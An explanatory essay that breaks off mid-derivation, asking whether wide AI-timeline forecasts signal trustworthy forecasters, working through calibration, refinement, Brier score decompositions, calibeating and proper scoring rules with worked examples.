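# Is wide uncertainty a sign of a trustworthy forecaster of AI progress?

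## What is a wide forecast of AI progress, and why would anyone trust it more?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company heads, academic researchers and professional forecasters publish them. Their timelines differ in their central date and in their width, which is the gap between the earliest and latest dates the forecaster treats as likely.

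Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, predict when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up the AI. Ruth says 2029 to 2031, and Omar says 2027 to 2060. Ruth's forecast is more useful if she is right, since nobody can plan much around a 33-year window. Yet some careful people who follow AI would lean towards trusting Omar more, just because his range is wider.

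### Putting a forecast into numbers

Neither answer is complete until the forecaster says how sure he or she is of it. Forecasters usually do this by giving percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will have happened, and the 90th percentile is the date by which that chance has risen to 90%. The median is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after, and it is seldom midway between the other two in years. The period from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event will happen within it. Some researchers ask for 90% intervals, which are longer for the same belief, so Ruth's and Omar's intervals are comparable only if both use the same percentage.

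Real forecasters differ as much as the invented pair. The AI Futures Project, which builds mathematical models of AI development, calls the milestone that Ruth and Omar are forecasting the "Automated Coder". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave percentiles for when it will arrive, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Length of 80% interval |
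|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 3 years 3 months |
| Brendan Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 43 years 4 months |

All three distributions are right-skewed, rising quickly to a peak and then trailing off slowly into later years. Lifland's median is less than three years after his 10th percentile and more than forty years before his 90th. This shape is natural for a date that cannot be in the past and has no fixed limit in the future. It also means that nearly all the difference in width is at the late end. The three early ends fall within five months of each other, while the three late ends are spread over forty years. In practice, then, a wide AI timeline mostly means that the forecaster thinks the event may take far longer than expected.

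A single year is a poor summary of a skewed forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows this with Kokotajlo's forecast for a harder milestone, AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year in that forecast was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

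Many questions about AI have a yes or no answer, so the forecaster gives a single probability instead of a range. For these questions, the equivalent of a wide range is a probability close to 50%. An answer of 2% is as confident as one of 98%, though it may sound cautious. Statisticians measure the spread of a yes/no forecast as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports having given a 7% chance that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and Todd calls his estimate "woefully off".

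The two kinds of question can rank the same people's uncertainty in opposite orders. Kokotajlo has by far the narrowest range of the three, but his forecast gives a 50% chance that Automated Coder will arrive by November 2027, which is the most uncertain answer possible to a yes-or-no question. Lifland, whose interval spans 43 years, gives a chance somewhere between 10% and 50%, which is closer to a definite "no". Calling someone "uncertain about AI" therefore means little without saying which question they are uncertain about.

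### Wide ranges, disagreement and vague words

People also use "uncertainty" to mean three different things when they talk about AI timelines. It can mean the width of one person's distribution, as with Omar, or disagreement between people, or vagueness, as when someone says powerful AI "could be soon".

A pooled forecast can be wide because the individual forecasters are uncertain or because they disagree, and the two are easy to confuse. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), which works with surveys of economic forecasters, gives the variance of a pooled forecast as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose one forecaster centres on 2030 and another on 2050, each with a standard deviation of one year. The pooled variance is 1 + 100, which gives a standard deviation of about ten years. If two other forecasters both centre on 2040, each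 with a standard deviation of ten years, the pooled variance is 100 + 0. The two pooled forecasts are about equally wide, but the first is wide because two nearly certain people disagree, at least one of whom is badly wrong, and the second is wide because both people are unsure.

Disagreement among forecasters also can't be used to measure how uncertain each one is. Zarnowitz and Lambros compared the two in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, using American surveys from 1969 to 1981 in which economists gave both a best guess and a full set of probabilities for output and prices. The best guesses were generally closer together than the economists' own probabilities would suggest, so a reader who looked only at how much the economists disagreed would have underestimated their uncertainty.

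A forecast in vague words has no definite width. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second phrase sets a late limit, but "possibly" could mean 10% or 60%, and "could be soon" is compatible with both Ruth's forecast and Omar's. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) observes that vagueness often goes together with great confidence. He notes that people will declare that AI can never reason, which nobody can refute, but avoid refutable claims, such as that AI will never beat a human at Go. His remedy was a questionnaire of about thirty items, each to be answered with a probability or a 90% range.

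### The case for the wider range

Piper (2024) fairly directly advises trusting wide ranges in *Where AI predictions go wrong*, a Vox article that Portside reposted. She writes that the researchers and thinkers she respects most "tend to emphasize a wide range of possibilities". Nobody thinks a wider range is always better, since the best forecast would then be "some time in the next thousand years". The heuristic is strongest as a claim about people. When two forecasters answer the same precise question with similar evidence and report their ranges honestly, the one with the wider range is more likely to have judged correctly how much he or she knows, because nearly everyone who misjudges this gives too narrow a range.

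No forecaster has a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, because it has not happened even once, let alone often enough to grade anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states, "Forecasters cannot be calibrated on AGI directly." People therefore judge forecasters by other signs, and the width of a forecast is one that anyone can see.

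The main evidence for the heuristic comes from psychology. Experimenters ask people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90% sure contains it. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, review such experiments and report that these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. They call this fault overprecision, which means giving ranges narrower than one's actual errors justify. It differs from overrating one's own performance and from overrating oneself against others, both of which reverse on some tasks, so that people underrate themselves. In the studies they cite on this point, however, changing how the question was asked made overprecision larger or smaller but did not lead people to give ranges that were too wide.

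Carlini (2025) saw similarly narrow ranges in his readers' answers about AI, and language models also give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested how often models' 90% intervals contained the true number. The rate was 79.1% for the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2.

Narrow ranges may not always come from misplaced certainty. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that people who answer under uncertainty trade accuracy against informativeness, because they want a guess broad enough to be right and narrow enough to be worth saying. On this account, Ruth may know that 2040 is possible and leave it out because she is trying to be helpful. She would not hold a false belief, but her range would still mislead a reader who took it at face value and planned as if it had an 80% chance of being right.

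The history of AI also supports the heuristic, because confident people in both camps have been wrong. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within "three to eight years". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard by the AI Forecast Ledger, lists as misses Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about the end of radiology as a human job and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The scorecard picks the most prominent predictions, so its low hit rate is no guide to forecasters in general. The errors on the sceptical side are at least as large. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for the kind of mathematical breakthrough that came 21 months later.

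This history supports wide forecasts less than it first appears to. Todd reckons that almost everyone in the 18 months to October 2026 expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies expected only slightly faster progress than occurred. When most errors are in one direction, as here, moving the whole range earlier improves a forecast more than widening it. Lifland's range is much wider than Kokotajlo's because it extends later, which doesn't help if progress comes sooner than expected.

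Carlini (2025) is the clearest example of someone who holds this heuristic and recommends it to others. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he says that he has very wide error bars on the future of language models "and I think you should too". He would not be surprised if they did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or if in five years they were only cheaper and somewhat better than they are now, but he expects something in between.

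Carlini argues partly from his own experience. In his talks from about 2018 to 2021 he treated language models as toys, and he kept doing so after several models that he now calls groundbreaking. He also argues that physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but we know of no comparable law that limits language models, and they have already passed most of the limits that critics set for them. On the other hand, he points to the American space programme as a case where rapid growth ended. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and anyone extrapolating in the mid-1960s might have expected bases on the moon, but the funding then fell. AI could likewise run short of funds, data or computing power. Carlini still believes that something will get in the way, and admits to having "no earthly idea" what.

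He also lists what would change his mind, so his position is more than a refusal to commit. A year or two without any demonstration that models can help to train their successors would make him doubt the fast future, and a run of expensive models that barely improve on the last would point to the slow one. But his advice has oddly few numbers by the standard of his own questionnaire. "I wouldn't be surprised" could mean a probability of 5% or 40%, and readers cannot tell how wide his error bars are without percentages for the two extremes.

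### What else a wide range can mean

Omar's range may be wide simply because he knows very little. An honest person who had never thought about AI would also give a range of decades. Piper quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that AGI by 2027 is plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out", and says she sympathises with it. That may be an accurate description of the state of knowledge, but ignorance is a strange reason to trust a forecaster more. Ord, who himself argues for broad timelines, imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's distribution explained and replies that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a good summary, though it understates how much information the forecast contains.

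Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so things that a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a toy model of the weather to show that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Each day the atmosphere is in a new state, and the weather is that state plus some random noise. An expert who observes the state can give an 80% interval about 2.6 units long. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and gives the same long-run distribution every day, with an 80% interval about 3.6 units long, so they cannot say whether tomorrow will differ from today. Both forecasters are well calibrated, and their intervals contain the outcome on 80% of days.

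Forecasters may also widen a forecast because they distrust their own tools, which shows neither ignorance nor special insight into AI. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out. Lifland moved his forecast later for a similar reason. He had done the same with an earlier model, and now thinks his adjusted date was more accurate than the model's. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same date. The heuristic would rank Lifland first of the three, even if Kokotajlo is right to treat that agreement as evidence.

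The least respectable reason for a wide forecast is hedging, which means giving a wider range than one believes in order to avoid being seen to be wrong. Forecasters are tempted to hedge because most people, as Ord remarks, treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened. A forecaster who has seen colleagues criticized this way has a motive to answer "2027 to 2060" while privately expecting 2032, and a listener who hears only the range cannot tell that the forecaster is hedging.

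## In theory, when is a wide range better than a narrow one?

Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters be judged on how sharp, or narrow, their forecasts are, provided the forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time should widen them. Among calibrated forecasters, those with narrower intervals are more useful.

Calibration comes first because other people have to act on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city and hears a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can decide whether to take an umbrella without studying the forecaster's habits. A timid traveller can take one whenever the chance is above 20%, and a hardy one only when it is above 99%. Similarly, a ministry could act on a calibrated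 70% chance of an AI milestone without knowing anything else about the forecaster.

### Why calibration alone is cheap

A "climatological" forecaster is calibrated despite knowing only the long-run frequency, or base rate. On a yes-or-no question such as whether it will rain, this forecaster says "30%" every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days. More generally, the 2017 paper *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* treats a forecast as calibrated if and only if it is the correct expectation given some set of information, and that set can be very small.

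Counting how often intervals contain the outcome is an even weaker test. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts using an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which an imaginary forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always centres the forecast half a unit too high, another centres it half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes it 30% too wide. Every forecast is wrong in a way that a supervisor could fix, yet the 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.5% of the time.

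For this reason, the rule about sharpness requires a strict kind of calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one. They also constructed forecasts that pass the coverage test but are narrower on average than the true distribution. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020), the economist Alexander Tsyplakov proved the conjecture in 2011 for forecasters who meet a stricter condition, which Hamill's forecaster fails. Across all the occasions when a forecaster gives the same forecast, the outcomes must follow the distribution in that forecast.

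### Ten AI milestones

Pohle also points out that perfectly calibrated forecasters are rare, so a rule that compares only them is of limited use. It cannot rank a vague but calibrated forecaster against an informative but overconfident one.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of ten AI milestones will happen by a deadline, and five of the ten do. Leah says 50% every time. Samir gives 80% to five milestones, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Nadia splits the milestones into the same two groups but says 95% and 5%.

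The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Leah scores 0.5² = 0.25 on every milestone. Samir scores 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the eight milestones where he favored the correct outcome and 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the other two, which averages 0.16. Nadia scores almost 0 on each of the eight and about 0.9 on each of the two, which averages 0.1825.

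Nadia is overconfident, because events she calls 95% likely happen only 80% of the time. She still beats Leah, who is perfectly calibrated. To see why, we can write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, as *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) does. The paper treats forecasting as sorting events into bins and labeling each bin. All the events to which a forecaster gives the same probability go into one bin, and that probability is the label. The calibration part is the average squared difference between the label and the frequency with which events in the bin happened. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each bin, so it is low when the events in a bin turn out alike.

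| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Samir | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Nadia | 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

All of Leah's loss is refinement loss, because her only bin mixes five milestones that happened with five that didn't. Samir and Nadia have the same bins, each with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so both have a refinement loss of 0.16. Nadia loses another (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 because the probabilities she gave her bins don't match how often the milestones happened.

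Meteorologists usually split refinement further, into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty here is the variance of the ten outcomes, 0.25, which no forecaster can change. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. It is zero for Leah and 0.3² = 0.09 for the other two, because the frequencies in their bins, 80% and 20%, are each 30 points from the overall 50%. Nadia therefore beats Leah as long as her overconfidence adds less than 0.09 to her score. Even if she had said 100% and 0%, it would have added only 0.04, giving her a score of 0.20, though some other proper rules, such as the log score, give an infinite penalty for a single miss at 100%.

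Nadia scores well despite her overconfidence only because she is good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. If only three of her five likely events had happened, along with two of her five unlikely ones, she would have scored 0.3625, far worse than Leah. Being too cautious also worsens a score. If Samir had softened his forecasts to 60% and 40%, he would have scored 0.20, the same as Nadia would have scored by claiming certainty.

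A reader who trusted the forecaster with the widest range would choose Leah, who comes last. The example favors Nadia, and I could as easily have given her worse judgment. Still, it shows that a confident but miscalibrated forecaster can be more useful than a calibrated one whose forecasts are uninformative.

### How to pass a calibration test while knowing nothing

Leah had to know at least that about half of the milestones would happen. A theorem that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998 shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Someone who forecasts a long series of yes-or-no events, and learns each outcome before the next forecast, can end up calibrated whatever happens, even if an adversary picks the events to prevent it. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the paper took seven years to reach print, after many editors rejected it because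 they thought the result "cannot be true".

The forecaster has to randomise. If the method always gave one definite number, the adversary could make it rain exactly when that number was below 50%, and every forecast would be badly off. With randomisation, the adversary knows the odds of each forecast but not which one the forecaster will give.

Foster and Hart (2021) give a simple method. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each one. The tally is the number of times the event happened after that forecast, minus the number expected if the forecast were right. Suppose the forecaster has used 60% five times and the event happened every time. The expected number was three, so the tally is +2 and 60% has been too low. Suppose the forecaster has also used 70% ten times and the event happened six times. The expected number was seven, so the tally is −1 and 70% has been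 too high.

If some forecast has a tally of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, there is always a neighbouring pair, such as 60% and 70%, where the lower forecast has a positive tally and the higher one has a negative tally. This is because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, so the sign must change from positive to negative somewhere between them.

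The forecaster now chooses between the two neighbours at random, picking 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3 so that the tallies cancel on average (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0). If the event happens, choosing 70% moves its tally towards zero and choosing 60% moves its tally further away. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. We can measure the average effect by multiplying each tally by the change in it and weighting by the probabilities. If the event happens, the average is 1/3 × 2 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 1 × 0.3, or about 0.07. If it doesn't, the average is −1/3 × 2 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 1 × 0.7, or again about 0.07. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The 0.07 comes from the ten-point gap between the neighbours, and a finer grid makes it smaller.

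At no point does the forecaster think about the event itself. Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name, because the method only repairs the past record. (The "hedging" in their title is the financial kind, in which one error offsets another, and has nothing to do with widening a forecast to avoid blame.)

Hart's own proof uses game theory and does not construct a method. If the forecaster knew how the adversary chose the weather, calibration would be easy, since the forecaster could announce the true probability each day. So the forecaster has a good reply to each of the adversary's strategies, and the minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that one randomised strategy is good against them all. Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so a thousand forecasts are enough for an expected error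 of ten percentage points.

The theorem matters for interpreting a long record of forecasts on short-term questions. Few people have made a thousand forecasts about AI that have already come due, and nobody could use this trick on a single date for AGI. Foster and Hart think the theorem may make famous cases of good calibration somewhat less mysterious. For example, of the 107,962 events to which the American website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance in its election and sports forecasts, 9% happened. Another case is the "superforecasters", people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Foster and Hart say only that calibration is easy enough that nobody should be surprised to find it, not that these forecasters are balancing tallies. They also note that such forecasters face harder tests, such as the Brier score.

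### Refinement as the test of expertise

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that expertise shows in refinement, because a forecaster can guarantee calibration, but not refinement, without any knowledge. If rain is a fair coin toss each day, no method of sorting the days can bring the refinement part of the Brier score much below 0.25 in the long run. But if rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can put the days after a first rainy day in one bin and the days after a second in another. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the variance in each bin is only 0.09. In practice, Foster and Hart recommend grading experts by the full Brier score, which includes both calibration and refinement.

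Refinement also matters more than calibration because other people can correct poor calibration. A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one is badly calibrated, but a listener who notices the pattern can tell which days will be rainy. Nobody can learn this from Leah's forecasts, because she gives the same probability every time.

Foster and Hart use the term "calibeating" for making this repair as the forecasts come in. The simplest method is to replace each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that same forecast before. When Nadia says 95%, a listener who knows that 80% of her earlier 95% forecasts came true should treat the forecast as 80%. In the long run, this listener's Brier score is better than Nadia's by at least the calibration part of her score, whatever the events are.

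However, the long run can require many forecasts. Under Foster and Hart's guarantee for a forecaster with two labels, the listener can still fall short of the target by up to 2(ln t + 1)/t after t forecasts. After ten forecasts that is 0.66, so the guarantee is useless. After a thousand it is about 0.016, which is less than the 0.0225 penalty for Nadia's overconfidence. Refinement is also misleading in small samples. A forecaster who gives each of ten milestones a different probability has one event in each bin, and so gets a perfect refinement score even with no skill.

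Several papers extended calibeating in 2026. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is equivalent to a standard problem in machine learning, predicting nearly as well as the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. In the paper's method, the listener runs a separate learning program for each label, one for the days when Nadia says 95% and one for the days when she says 5%. The paper also shows how to beat many forecasters at once, with a guarantee that weakens only with the logarithm of their number. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) obtained guarantees that hold simultaneously for a whole family of proper scoring rules.

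Foster and Hart (2026) found in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score's standard is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but the same is not true of refinement. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different proper rule. Which of two calibrated people has the better information can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

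### Why better-informed forecasters are narrower on average

For dates and other quantities, the link between knowledge and width comes from the law of total variance. Let Y be the outcome and I the information that a forecaster has. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|I)] + Var(E[Y|I])

The left side is the variance of the outcome for someone who knows only the base rate. The first term on the right is the average variance that remains after the forecaster has used the information, and a calibrated forecaster's ranges match it. The last term measures how much the forecaster's best guess moves from case to case. The left side is the same for everyone, so calibrated forecasters whose best guesses move more must have less variance left over. In the toy model of the weather, the total variance is 2, which splits into 1 + 1 for the expert who sees the state of the atmosphere and 2 + 0 for the climatological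 forecaster, whose best guess never moves. Samir's score follows from the same law applied to yes-or-no events, with 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that if one person knows everything another knows and more, and both use what they know correctly, the better-informed person's expected score is at least as good under any proper scoring rule. When each knows something the other doesn't, neither is guaranteed to do better under every such rule. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) covers some of these cases. When two calibrated forecasters predict an average, the one whose best guesses vary more, in a precise mathematical sense, does better.

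More information narrows a calibrated forecaster's range only on average, and it can make a particular forecast wider. Suppose an outsider gives a 90% chance that a company will release a model by March. An insider also knows whether the training run has hit trouble. Four times in five it hasn't, and the insider gives a 100% chance. One time in five it has, and the insider gives 50%. Both are calibrated, and the insider's variance averages 0.05, against 0.09 for the outsider. But when the run has hit trouble, the insider is less certain than the outsider, and it would still be right to trust the insider. An AI timeline is usually a single forecast, with no other cases to average over.

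The law also concerns variance, and the widths of 80% intervals may not follow it when a forecast has a long tail, as AI timelines do. For example, suppose an event has a 92% chance of coming in 2030 and an 8% chance of coming in 2130. The 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is just the year 2030. A forecaster then learns either that 2030 is certain or that 2130 has a 16% chance, and the two findings were equally likely beforehand. In the second case, the 90th percentile moves to 2130 and the interval becomes a century long. The forecaster knows more than before in both cases, but the average length of the interval across them has risen from zero to fifty years.

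### The same width from different causes

The argument from the law of total variance depends on the forecasters being calibrated. Pohle adds an uncalibrated forecaster to the weather model, who gets a noisy reading of the atmosphere and treats it as exact. If the noise has half the variance of the state, the four kinds of forecaster compare as follows. The "justified" length is how long an interval around the forecaster's best guess must be to contain the outcome 80% of the time.

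| Forecaster | Stated 80% interval | Justified 80% interval | Mean squared error of best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| Noisy reading, treated as exact | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.50 |
| Noisy reading, corrected for noise | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| Base rate only | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.00 |

The forecaster who trusts the noisy reading gives intervals as long as the true expert's, but they contain the outcome only about 70% of the time. To correct for the noise, this forecaster should move each best guess a third of the way back to the long-run average and make the interval about 15% longer. In this case, the wider range is better. The base-rate forecaster has even wider intervals and the least accurate best guesses of all.

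Width therefore mixes two things, which a simple formula separates:

s = k × t

Here s is the width the forecaster states, t is the width their real errors would justify, and k is an honesty factor. An honest forecaster has k = 1. An overprecise forecaster has k below 1, as most people seem to, and a hedging forecaster has k above 1. "Honesty" is a loose term here, since an overprecise forecaster may sincerely believe the range. In the table, k is about 0.8 for the forecaster who treats the noisy reading as exact and 1 for everyone else.

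A wide range can come from a high k, which is a reason to trust the forecaster more, or from a high t, which is a reason to expect less from the forecast. Ruth's two-year range and Omar's 33-year range could differ for either reason. If they have the same evidence, and it justifies 33 years, then Omar is honest and Ruth's k is about 0.06. If Ruth has evidence that narrows the date to two years, both are honest and she knows more. The advice to trust wide ranges is sound in the first case, but in the second it favors Omar, who knows less.

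Which story is more likely depends on how forecasters differ. Taking logarithms gives log s = log k + log t. If honesty and knowledge vary independently, the share of the variation in width that comes from honesty is Var(log k) / (Var(log k) + Var(log t)). This share is close to 1 among people who have read the same papers but differ in how sure they feel, so width is a good guide to honesty in that group. It is close to 0 among equally careful people when some have worked on the question for years and others are new to it. Honesty and knowledge may not be independent, however. If the people who know least are also the most overconfident, their large t and small k will offset each other, and their ranges will be about as wide as an expert's.

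With enough past forecasts, an outsider can work out t from the size of the errors, and k by comparing that size with the stated widths. But a single forecast of a date that hasn't arrived gives only s.

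## Do scoring rules reward forecasters for widening their ranges?

Once enough dates have arrived, a grader can use a formula called a scoring rule to compare forecasts with outcomes and reduce each forecaster's record to one number. A poorly chosen rule rewards the wrong width. If the grader only counts how often the ranges contained the outcome, forecasters do best by giving infinitely wide ranges. Penalizing width can go too far the other way. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a published criterion that adds the forecaster's stated variance to the squared error of the best guess. Stating a smaller variance always lowers the total, so forecasters do best by naming a single value and claiming to be certain of it.

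A proper scoring rule avoids both faults. S(P, Q) is the average penalty that a forecast P receives when outcomes follow the distribution Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Someone who believes Q therefore minimizes their expected penalty by reporting Q. All scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

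### Three ways to score a range

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density if the outcome is continuous. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 30% scores 1.20 nats, and one who gave it 3% scores 3.51 nats. The probabilities they gave to other outcomes don't affect the score.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the whole forecast. For a date, the grader takes the probability the forecaster gave of the event happening by each possible deadline, scores it with the Brier score, and adds up the results. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2029 and 100% by the end of 2030, and it arrives in 2029. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 and 0, so the CRPS is 0.33 years. If the forecaster had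 named 2032 with certainty, the forecast would have been completely wrong for the ends of 2029, 2030 and 2031, and the score would have been 3 years, the same as the error in the date.

The CRPS depends on how far the forecast probabilities are from the outcome, but the log score does not. The forecaster in this example gave 30% to 2029. Someone who gave 30% to 2029 and the other 70% to 2100 would get the same log score, but a CRPS of almost 35 years.

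The interval score requires only the two ends of a forecaster's range. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. In general the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range, so an 80% interval gives 2/0.2 = 10. Moving the late end one year later always adds one point to the penalty and subtracts ten if the outcome is later still, so it is worth doing only while the chance of a later outcome is above 10%. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by ending the range at their true 90th percentile and, by the same argument, starting it at their true 10th.

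| 80% interval | Score if the outcome is 72.6 | Score if the outcome is 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 20 + 10 × 2.6 = 46 | 20 + 10 × 12 = 140 |
| 20 to 95 | 75 | 75 |

In both cases, only the wide range contains the outcome. When the outcome is 72.6, the narrow range still scores better because it misses by only a little and is 55 units shorter. The wide range scores better once the outcome passes 75.5.

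Epidemiologists often use this score. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), for example, applies the 80% version to epidemic forecasts. A weighted average over many intervals, plus the error of the median, approximates the CRPS. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) show how this weighted score can disagree with the log score. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190, far above both. Lower is better on both scores. The log score slightly favors the first forecast (9.37 against 9.69), because its wider spread put a little more probability near 190. The weighted interval score favors the second (87.8 against 103.9), because its mean was closer to the outcome.

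Bracher and colleagues argue that if the numbers were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, because its 95th percentile was 128 beds rather than 118. They also accept that the log score may be the better choice where a single badly wrong forecast would do serious harm. The forecasting website Metaculus chose log scores partly because it wants to forecast consequential events in the tails.

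Metaculus also limits how much the tails of a forecast can affect its score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a small, uniform amount of probability across every forecast of a date or number, so nobody receives an infinite penalty. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, the site scores the forecast as an answer to a yes-or-no question. On a question whose range ended in 2050, a forecaster who put 20% after that year would get the same score whether they had 2060 or 2160 in mind. AI timelines differ mostly at the late end, so a question like this would leave much of the difference in width unscored.

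### What a proper rule guarantees

Gneiting and Raftery describe propriety in terms of a forecaster's "best judgement". Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, object that the formal guarantee holds only for a forecaster who knows the true distribution. The definition compares S(Q, Q) with S(P, Q), the average scores for reporting Q and P when outcomes follow Q. If outcomes instead follow a third distribution R, the average scores are S(Q, R) and S(P, R), and either could be smaller.

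For example, suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. Leaving out a constant, the honest report would get an average log score of 2.00, where lower is better. Reporting 2 without believing it would get 1.19.

An old answer to this objection is that a forecaster's belief should already allow for being wrong, and the forecaster should then expect no other report to score better. Buchweitz and colleagues accept the argument but point out that, in practice, forecasts rarely express a belief that allows for this fully. Many are the output of a model that the forecaster doesn't fully trust. So the disagreement is largely about what to count as the forecaster's belief. Halstead, for instance, published a lower chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 than his model gave. If he believed the lower figure, a proper rule encouraged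 him to publish it.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best average score by reporting what they believe, but this may not give them the best chance of coming first. Contest prizes can therefore reward extreme forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper.

### Twice as wide or half as wide

Real forecasters are never exactly right, so it matters which errors a scoring rule penalises most. For example, an outcome might follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), while a forecaster reports the correct mean but a standard deviation of s.

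The log score for an outcome y is ln s + y²/(2s²) plus a constant. The average of y² is 1, so the average score is ln s + 1/(2s²) plus the constant, and the cost of reporting s instead of the correct value is

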